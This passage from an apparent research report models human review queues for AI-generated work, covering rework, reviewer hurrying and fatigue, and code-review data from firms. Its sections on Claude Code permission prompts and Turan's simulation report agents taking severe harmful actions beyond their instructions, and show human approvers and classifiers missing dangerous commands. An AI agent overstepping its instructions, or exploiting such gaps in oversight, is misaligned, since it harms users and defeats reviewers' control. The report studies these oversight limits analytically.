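A common approximation for several reviewers sharing a queue multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + cs²)/2, the unevenness factor from the single-reviewer formula. Under this approximation, the load above which AI shortens the average wait falls from 76% of what the team can review by hand with one reviewer to 69% with two and about 58% with three. With four or more, AI shortens the average wait at every load. The single-reviewer result still applies to platforms that give each reviewer a separate queue.

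The comparison so far assumes random arrivals. Burstier arrivals lengthen every wait, but in Kingman's approximation they favor AI in this comparison, although Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to make the problem worse. The left side of the condition becomes (ca² + cA²)/(ca² + cH²), where ca² measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are. As ca² grows, this ratio moves closer to 1, so AI meets the condition more easily. With a ca² of 2, the crossing point falls to 44% of capacity. With a ca² of 3, AI shortens the wait at every load. After a burst, a task waits behind many others, so their average length matters more than the chance of a single long one. Kingman's formula is less reliable at low loads, so the crossing points are approximate.

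### When errors come back later

The model also includes rework time in the original task, as if the reviewer found each missed error immediately and fixed it before starting anything else. In practice, the task leaves the queue and returns later as a new item. Queueing theorists have studied such returns since at least Takács's *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963).

Van den Berg, Boxma and Groenendijk (1989), in *Sojourn Times in the M/G/1 Queue with Deterministic Feedback*, give equations for the time a job spends on each visit when its first and later visits take different amounts of work. We can adapt them to the example by letting 15% of tasks return immediately to the back of the line. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait per task, counting both visits, falls from 0.71 hours to 0.59, which is still above the 0.55 for doing everything by hand. The wait falls because 30-minute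 reviews no longer have to wait for the repair of a task that was ahead of them. The tasks that need repair now wait twice, for a total of 0.96 hours.

If errors come to light only much later, the repairs behave like extra random arrivals. The crossing point is then between the other two.

| Change to the model | AI shortens the average wait when the load, as a share of capacity by hand, is above |
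|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Repairs return much later | 69% |
| Repairs return at once to the back of the line | 61% |
| Two reviewers share a queue | 69% |
| Three reviewers share a queue | 58% |
| Four or more reviewers share a queue | Any load |
| Burstier arrivals (ca² = 2) | 44% |
| Much burstier arrivals (ca² = 3) | Any load |

All of these changes make AI look better. AI can in principle lengthen waits while saving time, but in this example that result depends heavily on having one reviewer who finishes each repair before doing anything else.

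The overload threshold, by contrast, depends only on the total amount of work, so it stays the same whether repairs happen at once or later. It does change if repairs can also fail. Takagi and Sakamaki's *Symbolic Moment Calculation for the Sojourn Time in M/G/1 Queues* gives the stability condition for Takács's queue, in which a job can return after any visit. If jobs arrive at a rate of λ per hour, each visit takes b hours on average, and a job leaves for good with probability ν after each visit, the queue is stable only if λb is less than ν.

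Bartolucci and Vivo assume that an error can escape only once. If 15% of repairs also failed and needed another repair of the same average length, the average human time per task would rise from 51 minutes to almost 55. At 1.1 tasks an hour, that is just over the team's capacity, so even sending every task through AI would no longer stop the backlog from growing. If 30% of repairs failed, AI would save no human time.

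*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the same problem with computing capacity. In one example, a weaker AI model answers in 60 milliseconds instead of 100, but 48% of its answers lead the user to ask again. Each task then takes an average of 1.92 attempts, or 115 milliseconds, so the weaker model uses 15% more capacity per task.

The timing of returns also matters when the load changes from week to week. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum (2014), in *Erlang-R*, model emergency patients who see a doctor, leave for tests and come back. If the arrival rate is steady, planners can treat all of a patient's visits as one long visit and still get the right number of doctors. If the rate varies noticeably during a patient's stay, this method gives the wrong number of doctors at certain times.

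Suppose a team sends 40 tasks through AI in the week before a product release, and the errors surface a week later. The team has 20 hours of review in the first week and 14 hours of rework in the second. Bartolucci and Vivo's model would put all 34 hours in the first week. A manager who measured only the first week would see 20 hours and conclude that AI had halved the work.

Returns can also change which tasks a reviewer should take first. Reviewers can usually shorten the line by starting with the tasks that need the least total work. Feng, Hu and Kuang (2025), in *Prioritizing Recurrent Services*, study two kinds of job that take equally long per visit but differ in how often and how quickly they return. The kind that returns less often needs less total work, so it should always go first unless its probability of return multiplied by its speed of return is higher than the other kind's.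 In that case, it should go first only while the backlog is large. Once the backlog is small, the reviewer should switch to the other kind, because those jobs take longer to come back. In their examples, always favoring the same kind sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes raises the total waiting cost by up to 16%. Their model has no new arrivals, so it describes clearing a backlog better than running a gate day to day.

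### How realistic are the numbers?

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their figures for illustration, but some evidence supports the pattern of many quick tasks and a few very long ones. In the study of agents' pull requests, for example, 28.3% merged instantly, while others formed an "expensive tail".

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. Some of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard chats. Chats of the kind the agent could handle became 16.8% shorter on average, but their lengths varied more. The 35% that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people, while those that a worker had to take over were 9.5% to 40.8% longer, depending on the reason.

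This spread is much smaller than in the model. If all the chats would otherwise have taken the same time, these differences alone would produce a squared coefficient of variation of about 0.2, compared with 1.25 in Bartolucci and Vivo's example. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues measured how long chats lasted, not how much worker time they took, and workers handled about three chats at once. A chat that the agent finishes alone may take almost none of a worker's time. Returns were common in this setting, with 43% of all chats followed by another contact about the same issue within a week, but the agent did not significantly change that rate.

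Review time is the number that a team can most easily change. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance of an error without review, p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of review would catch, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. If p∞ is zero and each half hour of review catches 63% of the remaining errors, then 41% of drafts must contain an error before review to match the 15% in the example.

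If the reviewer cuts review from 30 minutes to 15, errors escape in 25% of tasks instead of 15%. The average human time per task falls from 51 minutes to 50. But more tasks need long repairs, so at 0.5 tasks an hour the average wait rises from 42 minutes to 52. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, in *When to use speedup*, warn that in services where customers return, working faster during busy periods can similarly worsen congestion by creating more rework.

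## How do reviewers change their checking when the queue grows?

The queueing models described so far assume that the average review time is the same however many requests are waiting. People tend to speed up when work accumulates, and the easiest way for a reviewer to speed up is to check less. The queue then stays shorter, but more errors get through.

Suppose the standard gate's reviewer averages 6 minutes per request when there are up to three requests at the gate, and hurries to an average of 4 minutes when there are four or more. We can calculate the wait as in the M/M/1 model, by setting the rate at which the backlog rises from each level to the next equal to the rate at which it falls back.

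| Requests per hour | Average wait if the reviewer never hurries | Average wait with hurrying | Average review with hurrying | Reviews finished in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 9 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 31% |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 40% |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 13 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 50% |
| 12 | Grows without limit | 22 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 70% |

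An increase from 8 requests an hour to 12 would overload a reviewer who never hurried. If the reviewer hurries, the increase adds only 13 minutes to the average wait and shortens the average review by less than a minute. But by the formula for diminishing returns in the previous section, if a 6-minute review misses 20% of errors, a 4-minute review misses 34%.

A manager who tracks only waiting time could easily conclude that this gate is keeping up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether review time fails to rise as agents' operations become more complex.

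### When is a draft worth checking?

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for how much a reviewer should check when other tasks are waiting. The reviewer first glances at an AI draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error, from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations. The reviewer then chooses the review time r that minimizes

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Here θ is the loss from delaying other tasks for each hour the reviewer spends checking. K is the expected loss if an error escapes. κ is the rate at which checking catches errors. If κ is 2 per hour, half an hour of checking catches 63% of them.

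When the reviewer starts checking, the expected loss falls at a rate of κKπ per hour. If that is less than θ, checking isn't worth the delay it causes. The reviewer should therefore check a draft only if

π > θ/(κK)

Above this threshold, π*, the best review time is ln(π/π*)/κ. With κ at 2, doubling the risk adds 21 minutes of review. The reviewer stops once the remaining risk has fallen to π*, so π* is also the highest error risk that gets past the gate.

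A busier queue raises θ because each extra minute of review delays other tasks by more. The average wait grows with utilization ρ as 1/(1 − ρ), so the extra wait caused by a little more work grows as 1/(1 − ρ)². If review times stayed the same, raising utilization from 80% to 90% would make θ, and therefore the threshold, at least four times as high.

But θ also affects review times, which affect how busy the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a value of θ that is consistent with the review times it produces. In their example, 0.75 tasks arrive per hour, κ and K are both 2, and an escaped error takes 1.5 hours to repair on average. They compare a workflow where most drafts show a moderate number of warning signs with one where high-risk drafts are more common. The last column of the table shows the results if the reviewer kept the old threshold despite the riskier drafts. The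 averages for risk, review time and escaped errors follow from their formulas.

| | Mostly moderate drafts | More risky drafts | More risky drafts, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error risk before review | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Threshold for checking | 0.106 | 0.329 | 0.106 |
| Average review time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 9% | 32% | 11% |
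| Utilization | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| Average wait | 0.75 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

When drafts become riskier, the reviewer spends a third less time on each one, and errors escape more than three times as often. Keeping the old threshold would prevent most of those errors, but it would add an hour to the average wait.

Checking less thoroughly as the queue grows is rational, and even a fully alert reviewer facing the same trade-offs would do it. The model also predicts that checks become less thorough when more drafts need careful review, since busy periods such as the end of a quarter often bring harder cases too.

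The rule treats K as fixed, which is a weakness if the same team repairs the errors. In the example, an hour spent checking a draft with error risk π initially saves 2 × 1.5 × π = 3π hours of repairs. When π is above one-third, checking saves more human time than it takes. The threshold of 0.329 is just below that point, but if congestion raised it above one-third, the reviewer would skip checks that would have shortened the queue.

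For the same reason, the equations can have more than one solution, and the team checks less in the more congested ones. Bartolucci and Vivo use the least congested solution, which they expect a lightly loaded team to reach. They do not model how a team might move from one solution to another.

### Older models of care and speed

*Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models services in which spending more time on each customer raises quality but lengthens waits. Customers choose a provider by quality, price and delay. As more providers compete, each works more slowly and charges more. Approval gates don't usually compete on price, so that result may not apply to them, but reviewers face the same trade-off between quality and delay.

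*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the probability of a given diagnosis stays within a range, and to decide once it leaves. The range depends on current congestion and, under some conditions, narrows as congestion grows. Unlike Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer, who responds to average congestion, this tester adjusts from moment to moment.

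*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) adds the operator's tiredness to the model. The operator, such as someone scanning airport luggage, can handle each task with high or normal care, skip it, or sometimes rest first. High care earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires the operator faster. Each task adds to a penalty for as long as it waits.

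A careful review is worth the same however long the queue is, but it delays every request waiting behind it. If careful reviews took 8 minutes and normal ones 4, choosing a careful review would add 8 request-minutes of waiting with two others in line, and 40 with ten. As the queue grows, the best choice therefore changes from high care to normal care, then to rest if the operator is overtired, and finally to skipping tasks.

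Gupta and Srivastava prove that the choices follow this order if the queue is almost never empty and the actions take sufficiently different amounts of time. Otherwise, they may not. In one of their examples, skipping is best at some queue lengths between those for high and normal care, and again at longer ones. Their model also has no penalty for what a skipped task might contain. At an approval gate, skipping would mean refusing a request or letting it through unread, which could do serious harm.

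These models describe what reviewers should do, which isn't always what people do. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants stopped testing too early when congestion was low and too late when it was high. They were less accurate than they could have been and incurred higher congestion costs. If reviewers behave the same way, they will cut back their checks less than the models recommend when the queue is long, but they will also check less thoroughly than they should when it is short.

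### Hospital staff speed up, then slow down

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured how staff at a large US teaching hospital responded to workload. They analyzed 17,000 trips by staff who move patients around the building, and the stays of 2,740 patients in the heart and chest surgery unit.

| | Patient transport | Heart and chest surgery |
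|---|---|---|
| Average service time | 13 minutes | 12.9 days |
| Effect of higher load | 20% more load: trips about 3% faster | 10% more load: stays about 20% shorter |
| Effect of sustained overload | Load 0.1 above average for 4 hours: trips 0.9% slower | Load 0.01 above average for a week: stays 2%, or about 6 hours, longer |

Load here is the share of transporters or beds in use, and it averaged a little under 0.8 in both services. Staff cannot maintain the faster pace, by these estimates. If load in the surgery unit rose by 10% and stayed there for a week, the later slowdown would cancel most of the initial gain in speed.

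Quality also fell. A 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% higher risk of death. Early discharge was associated with a small increase in deaths after patients left the hospital. Kc and Terwiesch could not measure errors in patient transport.

The surgery unit is probably the closer comparison for approval gates, because a reviewer can stop reading early much as a doctor can discharge a patient early. A transporter has to complete the trip and can save time only by moving faster, and that gain was small. But a patient's stay includes days of recovery as well as staff work, so the 20% figure shouldn't be used to predict review times.

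*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospital occupancy rises, patients' stays first get longer, then shorter, then longer again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. If reviewers at an approval gate reached this last stage, they would work more slowly as the queue grew, and the backlog would grow faster than the fixed-speed models predict.

### Fewer comments on agents' code

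Reviewers of AI-written code seem to check less as they gain experience, although it is unclear whether longer queues are the cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

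The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That figure includes the wait, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had more work waiting and checked less out of habit.

Better code could also explain the higher approval rate, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. A pull request's waiting time had almost no correlation with whether it was approved, so there is little support for queue pressure as the cause.

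### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if a reviewer becomes less reliable with every request. An automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through, and sends the rest to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

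where ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance of a miss then rises by 2 percentage points with each review, up to 80%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass when everything is escalated |
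|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer always has at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action that the guard would have let through. But each review also makes the reviewer less reliable for later ones. Beyond a certain point, this loss of reliability outweighs the benefit of the extra reviews, so escalating more actions makes the system less safe.

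Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. Psychologists have documented that vigilance declines during long periods of checking, but the exact numbers here depend on the slope, the floor and the capacity. One person labeled all the actions and chose mostly hard cases, which helps explain why so many dangerous ones pass even at the safest setting. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer, and never recovers by resting.

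Turan's formula is based on the number of past reviews, not the number of requests still waiting, so it models fatigue rather than a response to the queue. The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model skips the drafts that look safest, while Turan's becomes equally unreliable on every request. A tired reviewer who could still recognize the riskiest requests would probably do better than the simulated one.

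### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Most evidence from real permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic reviewer works. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are routine. Users push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

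To see whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt's text was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

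Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Testers answered one prompt at a time, so the number they had seen does not measure queue length, and the decline looks more like Turan's fatigue curve than a response to waiting work. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of a long session.

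Bartolucci and Vivo's rule can't easily explain these results. It assumes that the reviewer at least glances at each draft, and a glance should have revealed a clearly dangerous command. Still, testers had less reason to look than developers do, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so their K was close to zero. Developers working on their own systems might catch more.

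Some developers avoid the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on August 14, 2026, starting with its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code returns to human approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

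Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this gap.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic said that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action.

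Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Teams and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. The comparison was not randomized, and more productive users may have been more likely to adopt auto mode. If auto mode causes the increase, it adds to the load on code reviewers. A 25% increase would leave reviewers who were busy 80% of the time with no spare time, and their backlog would never level off unless they checked less.

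## What do records of real review queues show?

Code review has better records than any other approval gate, because services such as GitHub save the time of every pull request, comment and approval. They don't record when a reviewer starts reading or how long the reading takes. Researchers can therefore measure time at the gate for millions of requests, but they have to infer how much of that time was work rather than waiting.

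### Before and after agents at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happened to software companies after they adopted AI coding tools. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, by about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software combines a firm's coding activity with its staff records, calendars, use of AI tools and issue tracker. Chen and Stratton measure finished work by resolved issues and epics. An issue is one piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and an epic is a whole project or feature.

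Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that had not. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes trends that affect all firms alike. It isolates the effect of agents only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The method can't separate the effect of agents from the effects of other changes a firm makes when it adopts them, such as new review rules.

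Coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the numbers of resolved issues and epics did not rise significantly, and the August estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. These counts would miss a gain if issues had become larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average prediction did not change.

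Average review time rose by 49%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper's August version. Reviewers sent back about 25% of pull requests for changes, up from 13%. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so it doesn't explain the longer reviews.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14, with 445 million events from 655 firms and data up to August 2026. The November figures here come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

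| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% limit from August. The newer data include five more months and a different set of firms, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better agents. The claim that agents add no finished work may already be out of date, but finished work still rose by much less than the number of pull requests.

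Firms also moved people toward review. In the November version, labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor on review rose by 43.4%. Someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which makes it hard to add reviewers and limits how far a firm can pool them. Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These projections assume that nothing else becomes the bottleneck once review is faster.

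### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among individual developers. They combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. Because many apparent non-users now use AI privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

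They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. In the May 2026 version, developers with all three produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Pipeline Mag reports a later version with more than 500,000 developers, in which commits rose to 3.4 times their earlier level but releases still rose to only 1.3 times theirs.

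Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps that follow the writing of code, including review and release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. At 0.25, extra code helps a little. If code and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight, output is

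Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

However, review can't explain most of the gap. The biggest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.5 times as many pull requests, happens before a reviewer receives anything. Agents may write longer code for the same job, and developers may throw much of it away. The later drop, from pull requests to releases, happens during review, but also during testing, planning and the decision to publish. The number of releases can also understate output, because a team that publishes once a month can put more into each release.

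### Faster merges in public projects

Agents' pull requests in public projects often merge quickly, which suggests that review is not congested everywhere. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that agents' pull requests merged several times faster than human ones and attracted less discussion, even per line changed. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

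These fast merges can occur alongside long queues elsewhere, because a pull request that its own developer approves never joins a colleague's queue. Agents also tend to get easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 Python projects and found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks.

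Review of agents' work has also become more common. Agarwal and colleagues report that in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that merged had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. They warn that such findings depend on definitions. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

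Other records suggest that human reviews have become less detailed, with or without agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects in AI research and development. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, before coding agents were common, to about the same rate for pull requests with and without AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without AI. This pattern could arise because longer queues made reviewers hurry, or because reviewers let an AI tool make the routine comments.

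Comments per pull request rose at Chen and Stratton's firms, which seems to contradict this. Part of the difference may come from the unit of measurement. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines per human-submitted change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year. If reviewers had left the same number of comments on each change, comments per line would have fallen by about half. Changes per developer also rose by 51%, while the share that got a timely review fell. A congested gate would produce this pattern, although the larger changes would also have slowed reviewers down.

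### Surveys and vendors' figures

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had reviewed code professionally both before and after they began receiving AI-written code. The researchers then surveyed a larger and more varied group to test how widely the interviewees' accounts applied. Interviews and surveys like these can show what reviewers find difficult, but not how long requests wait.

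AI tools that review code may increase people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers, the people who look after public projects, before and after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Maintainers whose projects had not yet adopted it served as the control group. After adoption, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. People submitted noticeably more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected a quick response. If so, reviewing the extra requests took up part of the time the tool saved.

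Companies that sell tools for measuring or reviewing code have reported larger changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites an analysis of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells analytics for software teams. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros AI compared each organization's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use. It had no control group, so the results also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as hiring or project deadlines. The increase in review time is nine times the one Chen and Stratton found with a control group, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

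*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The answers are consistent with Chen and Stratton's results, but the survey collected opinions about the bottleneck and did not measure waiting times.

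Congestion can be hard to judge even from an accurate count of open items. Treude and Baltes mention that the Rust programming language project counted 1,281 open pull requests. By Little's law, pull requests would stay open for an average of almost 13 days if 100 arrived each day, and about 43 days if 30 did.

### Congestion or worse drafts?

Chen and Stratton's figures look like the steep part of a queueing curve. As an illustration, suppose that a firm's reviewers behave like a single M/M/1 queue and that agents change only the number of pull requests. If that number rises by 23%, the average time at the gate is multiplied by

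(1 − ρ)/(1 − 1.23ρ)

where ρ is utilization before agents. Setting this equal to 1.49 gives ρ = 0.59. The reviewers would have been busy 59% of the time before agents and 72% afterwards. The November figures for pull requests and total review time would give 50% and 68%.

This inference fails if agents also make each review take longer. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this, since AI can change the quality of drafts as well as their number. The table shows how longer reviews change the answer for the August figures.

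| Each review takes | Implied utilization before agents | Implied utilization after |
|---|---|---|
| As long as before | 59% | 72% |
| 10% longer | 43% | 58% |
| 20% longer | 29% | 43% |
| 30% longer | 18% | 28% |
| 49% longer | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

In the last row, reviewers are almost never busy, and the whole increase comes from slower reviews. The same two percentages therefore fit a fairly busy gate, an almost idle one, and anything in between.

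Revisions add to the problem, because the time from submission to approval normally includes the time the programmer spends on changes. Suppose a pull request takes 10 hours if the reviewer accepts it at once, and a round of changes adds 40 hours. When reviewers send back 13% of pull requests, the average is 15.2 hours. When they send back 25%, it is 20 hours, a 32% increase with no extra waiting for a reviewer. Reviewing the changes also takes up reviewers' time, much like the repairs in Bartolucci and Vivo's rework model.

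Congestion in this simple model also can't explain why finished work rose so little. A gate at 72% utilization still clears everything that arrives, so 23% more pull requests would mean 23% more decisions. If the reviewers had been at full capacity, the backlog would have kept growing and the average time would not have settled. Reviewers may instead have rejected more pull requests, or each issue may have needed more of them. In the November version, the number of pull requests per resolved issue rose by about 19%.

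The November version also splits the total time for pull requests into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, and the active review, which grew by 58.5%. If agents had only added more pull requests, the wait should have grown but the active review should have taken the same time. At first sight, the longer reviews suggest that the drafts were worse.

But the labor figures make that less certain. If the number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labor by 43.4%, labor per pull request rose by only about 6%. If each review had taken 58.5% more work, total labor would have more than doubled. If Chen and Stratton's estimate of review labor reflects the hours people spent, most of the increase in active review time was probably waiting too, while the programmer made changes or the reviewer dealt with something else.

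Direct evidence on the quality of agents' code doesn't settle the question either. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' code was about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs, and most differences were not significant. But all of these pull requests had already passed review, so reviewers may have removed any extra errors in the agents' drafts. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly at Chen and Stratton's firms, but this is weak evidence about drafts for the same reason. The share of pull requests that merged ranged from 38% for the agent Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex, so the quality of drafts may depend heavily on the agent and the tasks people give it.

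Stricter rules are a third possible cause. According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a firm that began requiring senior approval for AI-written code after outages. The engineer's project had only one senior engineer who could approve changes, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. If pull requests arrive at random times and someone reviews them all once a week, the average wait is three and a half days, even when there are few of them. More reviewing hours would shorten the wait only if the senior engineer also reviewed more often.

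### Records that could tell the causes apart

The time before the first review is the most useful place to start, because a reviewer who hasn't opened a pull request doesn't yet know how good it is. Researchers could compare pull requests from agents and from people that reached the same reviewer on the same day. If the agents' drafts are worse, any extra delay should come mainly after the reviewer first looks at them. A longer wait for everyone would not by itself show that volume is the cause, since long reviews of bad drafts also delay the requests behind them.

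To separate these effects, researchers need to know how many hours reviewers spend on each pull request. If the hours stayed the same while waits grew, the likely cause is more requests or fewer available reviewers. If the hours rose, either the drafts got worse or the standards got stricter. A firm could tell which by having reviewers judge a mix of old and new drafts by the same rules, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

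Submission, first-review and approval times would provide another test, because researchers can use them to reconstruct how many requests were ahead of each new one. In a congested queue, a pull request with ten others ahead of it waits longer than one with none. If the two wait equally long, reviewers are probably following their own schedule, like the senior engineer who looked once a week. Researchers have to run the test on individual reviewers or small teams, because a firm-wide average can hide one overloaded specialist among many idle colleagues.

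Such records may become harder to collect. Treude and Baltes note that some developers now review changes inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no comments on a pull request. Researchers who rely on those comments would count the changes as unreviewed. Some projects have turned off pull requests and will disappear from future samples. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that would directly measure review time and the number of defects found. Developers will review agents' changes with the code alone, with the prompt that produced it, with a short explanation, or with a full record of the agent's session.

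## Why does cost per task miss the loss of throughput?

Most estimates of what human approval costs are based on review time. The usual method multiplies the time spent on review by the reviewer's wage and adds the result to the cost of each task. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, a cost model for software projects that use agents, gives it as a formula:

cost of review = approvals per task × hours per review × hourly wage

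A second term adds the cost of rework, which is the share of outputs that reviewers reject times the hours needed to fix each one, again multiplied by the hourly wage. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with professionals on real work tasks, uses a similar method. Reviewing a draft takes an expert 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages, and the expert does the task by hand if the draft fails. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework for auditing agents before deployment, assigns the same fixed cost to every decision that goes to a person.

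Counting the cost of review is better than leaving it out. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that human workers charged $24.79 per task on average, while one of its agents cost $2.39, a saving of 90% before any human review. At *GDPval*'s average wage of about $47 an hour, a 6-minute review would add $4.73 and reduce the saving to 71%.

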